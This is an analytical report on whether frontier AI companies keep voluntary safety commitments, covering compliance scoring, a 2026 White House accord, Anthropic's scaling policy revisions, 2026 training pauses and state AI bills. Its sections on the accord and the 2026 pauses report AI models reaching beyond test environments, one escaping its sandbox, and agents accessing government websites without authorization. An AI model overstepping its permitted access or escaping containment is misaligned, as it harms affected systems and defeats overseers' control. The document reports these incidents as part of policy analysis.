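Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to check whether the companies kept their commitments. The commitments include no test of compliance, so the researchers turned phrases from the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The three indicators for the commitment on model weights, for example, are whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

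They then searched for evidence in what the sixteen companies had themselves published by the end of 2024, such as blog posts, research papers and safety policies, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion. The group blames much of the disagreement on vague commitments. For instance, it is hard to say what counts as advancing privacy.

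The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent.

The table shows how many of the sixteen companies had published enough evidence on some of the individual promises.

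| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Test for all the risks on the list | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety team | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

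Companies did best on promises that also served as good marketing. Developers want customers to know what their models can do, so all sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities. Joining a forum also takes little effort, and every company got that point by belonging to a consortium run by the government's AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, because they had agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models.

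The highest average for any commitment was 92 percent, for marking AI-generated sound and images. This figure overstates the industry's performance, because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and scored well by default. The eight that did averaged 84 percent, which is still the best result on the list.

#### The score on model weights

Securing model weights had the lowest average score, at 17 percent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and none met more than two of the three indicators, so the average could not exceed 21 percent.) Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any of the developer's safeguards, so this is one of the most serious promises on the list. It would be alarming if the eleven companies that scored zero had done nothing about it.

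A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence good enough to earn the point. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required the companies to publish detailed accounts of this kind, so a company could protect its model weights very well, tell nobody, and score zero without breaking its word. Companies also have a decent reason to keep quiet about security, since a detailed description could help a thief. The researchers acknowledge both points but reply that each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without risk.

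Some companies may also have scored zero on promises that had little or no relevance to them. Several signatories mostly use or adapt other firms' models and have few weights of their own to protect. The July 2023 text applied its model-specific promises only to models more powerful than any then on the market, but the researchers scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024. A July signatory whose flagship was no more powerful than GPT-4 would have had no obligations under those promises.

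The scoring was also generous because the researchers gave a company credit for a constructive step even if its other actions worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Even with such generous scoring, the companies averaged 53 percent, which is poor given that they had between them promised everything on the list.

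#### Did the commitments change anything?

Wang and colleagues' scores can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior, because they scored only signatories, only once, and had no scores from before 2023 for comparison. The study of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, by contrast, compared members with non-members over ten years. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' trade association, averaged 74 percent, while other signatories averaged 41 percent. The Forum may help companies keep their promises, but it is equally possible that large developers with safety teams publish more. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories scored better because their normal business already fitted the commitments.

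There is some evidence that companies worked on what they had pledged. Google reported on its progress in 2023. In the summer of 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of that article, the companies had made progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research but had less to show on sharing information and on reporting by outsiders. That fall, Salesforce reported that it had improved its red-teaming and reduced toxic output in one feature. FedScoop noted that it was unclear whether the companies had done any of this because of the pledge.

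These scores all cover the period up to December 2024. The leading developers have since published much more, partly because laws in Europe and California now require it and partly through their own safety frameworks, so the 17 percent figure is not a reliable description of their security today.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, suit the kind of company that signs, and require signatories to report publicly, for example after six months. When commitments are meant to end once a law passes, these reports would also help legislators tell whether a proposed law would add anything to what companies already do.

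### Canada's code and the bill that died

In September 2023, two months after the first White House signing, Canada's government published a voluntary code for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI systems. Wang and colleagues say its commitments cover accountability, safety, fairness, human oversight and robustness. Cohere, which also signed the White House commitments, was among the first to join, along with BlackBerry and the telephone company Telus. Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, refused, saying that Canada needed builders more than referees.

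Unlike the American code, the Canadian one was tied to a particular law. It set out measures for companies to apply ahead of binding regulation under the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which was then before Parliament as part of Bill C-27. This made it less vague than the White House clause, since nobody would have had to argue about whose regulations counted.

But the bill never passed. In January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and every bill that had not yet passed. The code remained, but the act it was meant to precede was no longer before Parliament.

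The government kept recruiting companies to the code after the proposed law failed, even though the code was designed to last until that law arrived. In March 2025 it announced new signatories, including the chip maker Intel, and published a guide to help companies put the code into practice. This is close to the ideal outcome for a company that dislikes regulation, because the company gets the reputation of a signatory indefinitely while giving up little.

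The bill died because of Trudeau's political troubles, which had nothing to do with AI or the code. Canada still ended up without a law, as one would expect if the industry had forestalled one. At most, the code may have made it easier for Parliament to take its time over the bill, which had already spent well over a year in committee. But many critics also thought the bill was badly drafted, and a privacy law in the same package gave the committee plenty of other things to argue about.

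The case shows a weakness in tying the end of a promise to a named bill. If the bill fails, it is unclear whether the promise lasts forever, has lapsed, or now depends on whatever the next government proposes. A promise that ends when "regulations" arrive can survive the failure of any single proposal.

### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a document at the White House with one page of text and one of signatures. Reports differ on its title. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* call it "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Others, including Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026), call it "The White House Accord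 on Super Intelligence". Both titles refer to the same document, with the same signatures and date. The first is probably the heading on the page, and the second the name Trump used when he posted it on his social network, since "super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI.

Five of the six companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, had also signed the 2023 commitments. The sixth, Elon Musk's xAI, was never publicly identified as a signatory in 2023. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple had signed the 2023 commitments but did not sign this time.

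The document asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks. First, the company monitors what its models can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. It must also make sure that its models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all three and makes sure the company acts on them.

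Recent disclosures clearly prompted the language about hacking. Mascellino reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments. The fourth layer also addresses a real problem. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find it harder to ignore a board committee that heard directly from the people giving such warnings, if its members were willing to overrule the executives.

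In some ways the accord is more demanding than the 2023 list. An auditor who examines a company's whole system of controls can find problems that a team hired to attack one model will miss, and the earlier list gave boards no role. But the four layers do not require a company to publish anything. The company picks the auditor, who reports to the board. A researcher who wanted to repeat Wang and colleagues' study on this accord would have very little public evidence to use. The layers also do not specify what counts as a "robust" control, so the study's first recommendation, precise wording, was not followed either.

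The tech companies' accord to police their own AI development has no penalties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". They add that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to.

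#### A law that might make sense "over time"

The document's only sentence on legislation says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law at some later point. That sentence contains no commitment, whereas the 2023 document included a promise to pursue binding obligations.

The accord does not end when a law passes, so it gives the signatories no new reason to want a weak one. But the only law the sentence mentions would codify "these steps", which would add little to what the signatories have already agreed to do. Any proposal for a stricter law, such as one letting the government stop a release, would have to come from outside the accord.

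The signatories and the administration described the accord differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it "a start" and said it was not meant to be "the only thing that we will ever do". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took as a declaration that the job was done. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

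Outside opinion was split as well. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the document as "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

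Pascal's objection would matter less if the accord were sure to lead to a law. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues give some reason to fear that it could make one less likely. Voluntary programs reduced people's support for strict rules most when a whole industry joined, and Zuckerberg presented this accord as one "that the whole industry could come to". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, which would have to pass any federal law, was at the meeting.

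The accord cannot have turned Trump against regulation, though, because earlier on the day it was signed he had promised that his government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". If the accord prevents or delays a law, it will do so by persuading members of Congress who might otherwise have voted for one, or by giving a later president a reason to wait. That president will also face the question of whether a promise made to one administration still counts under the next, as the 2023 signatories did when Trump succeeded Biden.

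## What do frontier AI companies' promises to pause depend on?

Frontier AI companies' promises to pause depend on their own test results and on what their rivals do. In 2023, Anthropic made a promise that it could loosen only in an extreme emergency. Since February 2026, its policy has explicitly required a delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, or if every close rival is being careful. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training and models in the second half of 2026, but neither tied a pause to a law, and each decides for itself when to resume.

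### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic wrote that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe.

The exception covered only extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in such a case if AI would help to stop the danger, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case in public as far as it could. A business rival with weaker safeguards would have fallen far short of this test.

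Anthropic kept the basic promise when it revised the policy in October 2024. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still begins with the commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic had ready, the company would use stopgaps. If those were not good enough, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it would pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was sufficient.

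But a footnote in the 2024 version added the competitor clause that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones. The clause applied only if the rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds and so put the world at serious risk. In return, Anthropic committed to publicly acknowledge how much risk AI systems posed, including its own, and to "invest significantly in making a case to the U.S. government" for regulation.

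This clause required Anthropic to start pressing for a law as soon as it lowered its own safeguards, though a law could not release the company from its policy. Anthropic could decide how hard to press, since "significantly" could mean a few meetings or a national campaign.

Anthropic also changed what its thresholds and safeguards meant, according to the record of updates on its website (Anthropic, 2026). The 2023 policy required stricter safeguards if a model showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive on its own. The 2024 version required only further testing, because Anthropic no longer thought that such abilities, at the level it had first described, called for the stricter safeguards.

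On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Eight days later, Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called the revision minor, and the timing does not prove that it would have missed the older standard. But a company that struggles to meet a safeguard can redefine it instead of waiting, and nobody outside Anthropic could check whether it had done so.

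### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The gap between the plans and the recommendations is small for some dangers and large for others.

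| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for every frontier developer | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current filters, access controls and security | Show that users and thieves are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, without a guarantee |
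| Help expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons | Extend the current protections to more uses and advise governments on detection | Show the same for well-resourced attackers | It makes no such forecast |
| Sabotage important systems that rely on it | Report on the model's abilities, its behavior and how staff monitor it | Show that the model will not make a later catastrophe much more likely | Yes, without a guarantee |
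| Automate AI research | Log and analyze all critical development work, run ambitious security projects and publish reviewed reports | Show that foreign states, malicious insiders and the model itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe | It expects to lead the industry, but guarantees no level of safety |

For new weapons and automated research, the recommendations would probably require security that can withstand most hacking operations by the leading states. Such security is expensive and slows research. So Anthropic moved its strictest measures out of its own commitments in the areas where it thinks the danger is greatest, and where a pause would be most likely.

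In their place, Anthropic took on more duties to explain its decisions publicly. It publishes a roadmap of goals for its safety work, and describes these goals as "not hard commitments". It must also publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, including why it thinks their benefits justify their risks.

If Anthropic judges that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, its Risk Report must also compare its safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. The 2024 clause required a significant effort to persuade the US government, whereas Version 3.0 requires only an account of whatever effort Anthropic made. This is a weaker duty, though it would be embarrassing to report no effort.

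### When Anthropic must still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists three scenarios in which Anthropic's obligations depend on what its rivals do. Two of them apply only to a "highly capable" model. Under version 3.1, from April 2026, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is a plausible main cause.

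Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a hypothetical ordinary year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, they would make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it must delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

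If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, Anthropic must at least match those competitors' overall safety, and delay until it can.

General upleveling applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that one competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at the same cost or less. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but it "will not necessarily delay" anything.

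Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all a few months away from a highly capable model. Anthropic and one rival are careful, but the other rival is not. Neither ground for a duty to delay applies, because Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and not all its competitors have strong safety measures. It may therefore go ahead even if it thinks the danger is severe. If the careless rival reformed or dropped out, Anthropic would have to match the careful one. Whether Anthropic is bound therefore depends on the least careful developer near the frontier.

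Anthropic designed the policy this way because it thinks that stopping alone would give the lead to a less careful company. But the situation in which the policy lets it proceed also looks like the usual one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei writing in November that US frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close.

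The burden of proof also favors going ahead. Rivals keep their most capable models and their security secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, in which case it will use its best judgment. If it is unsure how careful a competitor is, it does not have the strong evidence that would require it to delay.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, keeps the three scenarios and what Anthropic must do in each. It adds that Anthropic may hold back models in other circumstances, and "would strongly consider pausing" to make them safer. Anthropic had already clarified in April that it was free to pause whenever it saw fit. That freedom does not commit Anthropic to pausing, and any company has it without writing a policy.

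### The law that was supposed to follow

People who supported these policies in 2023 hoped that lawmakers would turn them into rules for every company, so that a company that had to pause would no longer fall behind a rival that did not.

Anthropic still holds this view. In version 3.0, it wrote that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Those third parties would decide which companies had to argue that their systems were safe, and whether the arguments were good enough. Countries would try to keep their rules consistent, so that developers did not move to wherever the rules were laxest.

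Part of the plan has worked, since California's SB 53 in effect requires the largest developers to publish a frontier safety framework. But the law lets companies choose their own thresholds and does not require them to pause when a model reaches one.

The rewrite also changed what Anthropic stands to gain from a law. Under the 2023 version, a company whose safeguards had fallen behind would have had to stop while its rivals took its customers, so it would have badly wanted a law that stopped them too. Version 3.0 leaves Anthropic free to continue if its rivals are careless. A strong law would make those rivals more careful, which might trigger Anthropic's duty to match them, while a weak law would change little. The current promise therefore gives Anthropic almost no financial reason to hurry a law along, and none to prefer a strong one. If Anthropic presses for strict legislation anyway,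 it must have other reasons, such as conviction or the hope of slowing its rivals.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky's reasons for the rewrite were the collective action problem, the old policy's distorted incentives, and a lack of political will.

In a November 2026 comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley put rough numbers on the collective action problem. Suppose AI has about an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60 percent if another company does. If Anthropic then stopped alone, it would lower the chance of a good outcome without making anyone else slow down.

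The conclusion depends on what happens if Anthropic keeps going. The 80 percent applies only if Anthropic's lead or example determines the outcome. If a careless rival builds equally powerful AI a month later, the world may get the worse odds anyway. Anthropic's own speed could also leave everybody less time to make AI safe, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic would need good evidence that its presence at the frontier makes other companies safer, and Amodei offers mostly anecdotes. He writes that when new recruits tell a rejected employer they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, that employer nearly always becomes more interested in the practice.

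The collective action argument also doesn't fully explain why Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without them. Anthropic replaced the promise before it had needed this exception, writing in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

The argument about incentives explains the timing better. On February 10, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic said that, in its judgment, Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. As the judgment became more subjective, the pressure that Karnofsky described could influence it more easily.

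He was also right about political will, at least in Washington. Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models by then, so the policy lacked the legislation it relied on to hold rivals to the same rules.

Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. People had taken the 2023 policy as a commitment to stop if safety fell behind, whatever other companies did. The policy's wording supports this reading, because it made an exception for an extreme emergency but not for ordinary competition.

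But the promise that Anthropic dropped in 2026 differed from the one it made in 2023. For sixteen months, a competitor clause in the policy's footnotes had made the commitment conditional. Anthropic had also always said that it would revise the policy. Changing the promise in a way that the policy allowed is different from releasing a model that the policy forbade.

That is a good defense against the charge that Anthropic cheated, but it does little to show that the company's promises are reliable. A promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic weakened its promise as that point was getting closer. Someone deciding in 2023 whether to support a law could reasonably, but mistakenly, have counted on the company to pause without one.

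The Centre for the Governance of AI, the research group that had pointed out Anthropic's incentive not to declare thresholds crossed, gave version 3.0 of the company's policy a mixed verdict, which seems right. Anthropic now commits to acknowledging when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. Under the old policy, such an admission might have forced it to pause, so it had a reason never to make one. An admission now has fewer consequences for the company, so the public may learn more, but it has lost the assurance that an alarming finding would lead to a pause.

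The rewrite has not entirely removed the old pressure to avoid declaring a model highly capable. If Anthropic makes that declaration, it may have to match careful rivals or delay. If it blacks out important parts of a Risk Report on that model, it must also get a full outside review of the report. These duties are lighter than a pause, but a company in a hurry would still prefer to avoid them.

### Competitor clauses at other companies

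The other leading developers also make some of their safeguards depend on rivals. The wording below comes from the frameworks they published in 2025.

| Company | What rivals' conduct changes | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones | "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |
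| Google DeepMind | It may not adopt its own framework's measures if others do not | adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
| Meta | A model crosses the top threshold only if it adds a danger that did not exist before | "uniquely enable" |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released such a system, and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

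The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but only slightly if the rival's are very weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI normally requires safeguards worth 8 out of 10 and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards worth 2. OpenAI could lower its own to 3 without breaking its commitment, provided it judged that the total risk would barely change. A third company with a similar clause could then point to two competitors with weak safeguards instead of one.

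Google DeepMind's wording gives it far more discretion. It presented some of its measures as recommendations for the industry collectively, saying they would protect society only if every relevant company adopted them. That is true of some safeguards. Stronger security for one company's model weights achieves little if a thief can steal an equally capable model from another company. But the clause doesn't specify how many companies must hold back, or for how long, and Google DeepMind did not promise to announce when it was relying on the clause.

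Meta said it would stop developing a model that crossed the threshold if it could not reduce the danger. Unlike the other companies' promises, this one weakens when a rival's model crosses the threshold first, without Meta having to decide or announce anything.

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, if that project shares its values and takes safety seriously. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would then have to stop competing because of a rival's good conduct, whereas Anthropic would only have to match such conduct. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, and few companies would readily conclude that their main competitor does.

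OpenAI's competitor clause lacks the duty that Anthropic accepted in 2024, to ask the government for regulation when it lowers its safeguards.

### The pauses of 2026

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause. One was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's frontier safety framework.

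The 2025 version of that framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. So the August pause looks partly like an if-then commitment working as intended. It doesn't clearly show that the commitment worked, because the evidence about Astra was preliminary and the escape alone might have made OpenAI slow down even without a framework.

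In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second pause in three months, after its AI agents exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. On September 28, it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior.

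Anthropic announced its own measures on November 30, in Amodei's second essay on pacing. One applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and lasts six weeks. The pause in releases is a separate decision and has no date. Some coverage mistakenly combined the two and described a six-week delay in releasing a model.

| What the company held back | What was to end the pause |
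|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of its most advanced models (September) | OpenAI's confidence that it had "additional safeguards" |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI announced no specific test |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | January, or later if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| General release of new Anthropic frontier models | Better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse |
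| Full internal use of one Anthropic frontier model | More testing, with stronger monitoring and controls |
| Use of each new Anthropic frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days, as an experiment |

Beaumont (2026) reported OpenAI's condition for resuming training in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The condition is very loose, since any new safeguard counts as additional and only OpenAI has to be confident. Beaumont described GPT-6.1 Astra as delayed, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI would not release it.

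Anthropic's conditions are a little firmer. The January date gives the public something to check, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's admission that the misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. But he did not publish the standard, so nobody outside the company could tell in January whether Anthropic had met it.

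Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay, whereas OpenAI's pauses followed failures that the company had to explain. The lack of an incident makes Anthropic's delay harder to verify. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. That is plausible for an outright lie, but less so for a delay that happened to suit the company's schedule.

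Other steps are harder to explain as convenience. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. People who can do that work are scarce, and a company that wanted only good publicity would have chosen a step that required fewer of them.

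Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a short pause may hurt a leading company less than its executives fear. A long pause could hurt more if rivals pulled ahead.

#### Did any of the pauses depend on a law?

The pauses were to end when the company was satisfied with its own safeguards or, for the 14-day wait, when the time was up. Unlike Microsoft's promise on facial recognition, neither company's pauses depended on Congress acting, so the worry that a company will accept a weak law to get out of its promise does not apply.

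Anthropic's measures are also the start of an interim code for the law it proposes, and Amodei hopes to "formalize" them over time. The 14-day wait is the clearest example. His proposed law would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a shorter wait first.

A law on those terms would tighten Anthropic's promise rather than release the company from it. Yet the trial could also give Congress a reason to settle for less, because the period a company uses in practice can persuade lawmakers more than the period it recommends. If lawmakers wrote 14 days into the law, Anthropic could support it without giving anything up. Nothing suggests that Amodei wants this outcome, since he has publicly asked for at least four times as long.

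Amodei thinks a general pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and the benefits are so large. He adds that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this promise is broader than anything in the RSP, because it has no competitor clause and no end condition. It depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and they have built their company on the belief that safe AI is possible.

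#### How much time the delay bought

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. In that model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

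The figure is so low mainly because Anthropic's other research carries on. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods and running smaller experiments, so the next model starts late but from a better position. The two judgments are also about different things, since six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead over its rivals and still make little difference to when somebody builds a dangerous system.

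The 14-day wait attracted less attention but would cause more delay. If Anthropic kept it up while AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. That estimate is generous, since it assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All these figures are medians of wide ranges, from a model of events that have no precedent. The comparison between them is more trustworthy than any one number because slowing every step of research causes delays that add up, which a single late start mostly does not.

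Lifland welcomed the essay but would instead make a pause depend on talks with China. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about a deal. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race anyway, and it would then go as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

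## Which AI laws have the frontier companies supported, opposed or tried to weaken?

Most frontier AI companies fought the early bills that would have let a government stop a dangerous model, and accepted laws that mainly require them to publish what they already do. Anthropic has supported more regulation than its rivals, but it persuaded California to soften a bill in 2024, and the federal bill it circulated privately in October 2026 was weaker than what its chief executive had proposed in public that June. As of the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models.

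### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The final version would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

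An earlier version of the bill went further, setting up a new state agency for frontier models and letting the attorney general seek penalties for poor safety practices before anyone had been harmed. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to legislators that it would support the bill if they dropped the agency and most of the penalties that could apply before harm occurred. Under its proposal, if a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the developer's safety plan when deciding whether the developer had been careful enough.

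Legislators made many of these changes in August. They dropped the agency and limited most penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener said he had accepted a number of Anthropic's proposals, though not all. So this is a rare case in which the public record ties a company's request to a weaker bill. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

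Anthropic had a respectable reason for its request. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so early rules could easily have created paperwork while missing the real dangers. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already promised a pause if safety fell behind, so the bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases required little that the company had not promised. Anthropic resisted letting the state punish a developer before a disaster, and its own policy had no outside enforcement.

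OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 even after it was amended. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Sam Altman had told the US Senate in May 2023 that he wanted a federal agency to license the most powerful models, which would have been stricter than SB 1047. Wiener replied that the bill only required large developers to do what they had already said they would do. Meta, which lets anyone download many of its models, feared being held legally responsible for what other people did with them.

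Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI had not yet published a safety framework.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. The companies got the veto they wanted, but several Democratic members of Congress, many investors and some academics had also asked for one, and nobody has shown whose argument persuaded him.

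### California and New York settle for disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasized transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took that approach. Unlike SB 1047, it does not ban releasing a dangerous model. For part of that summer, the bill required outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

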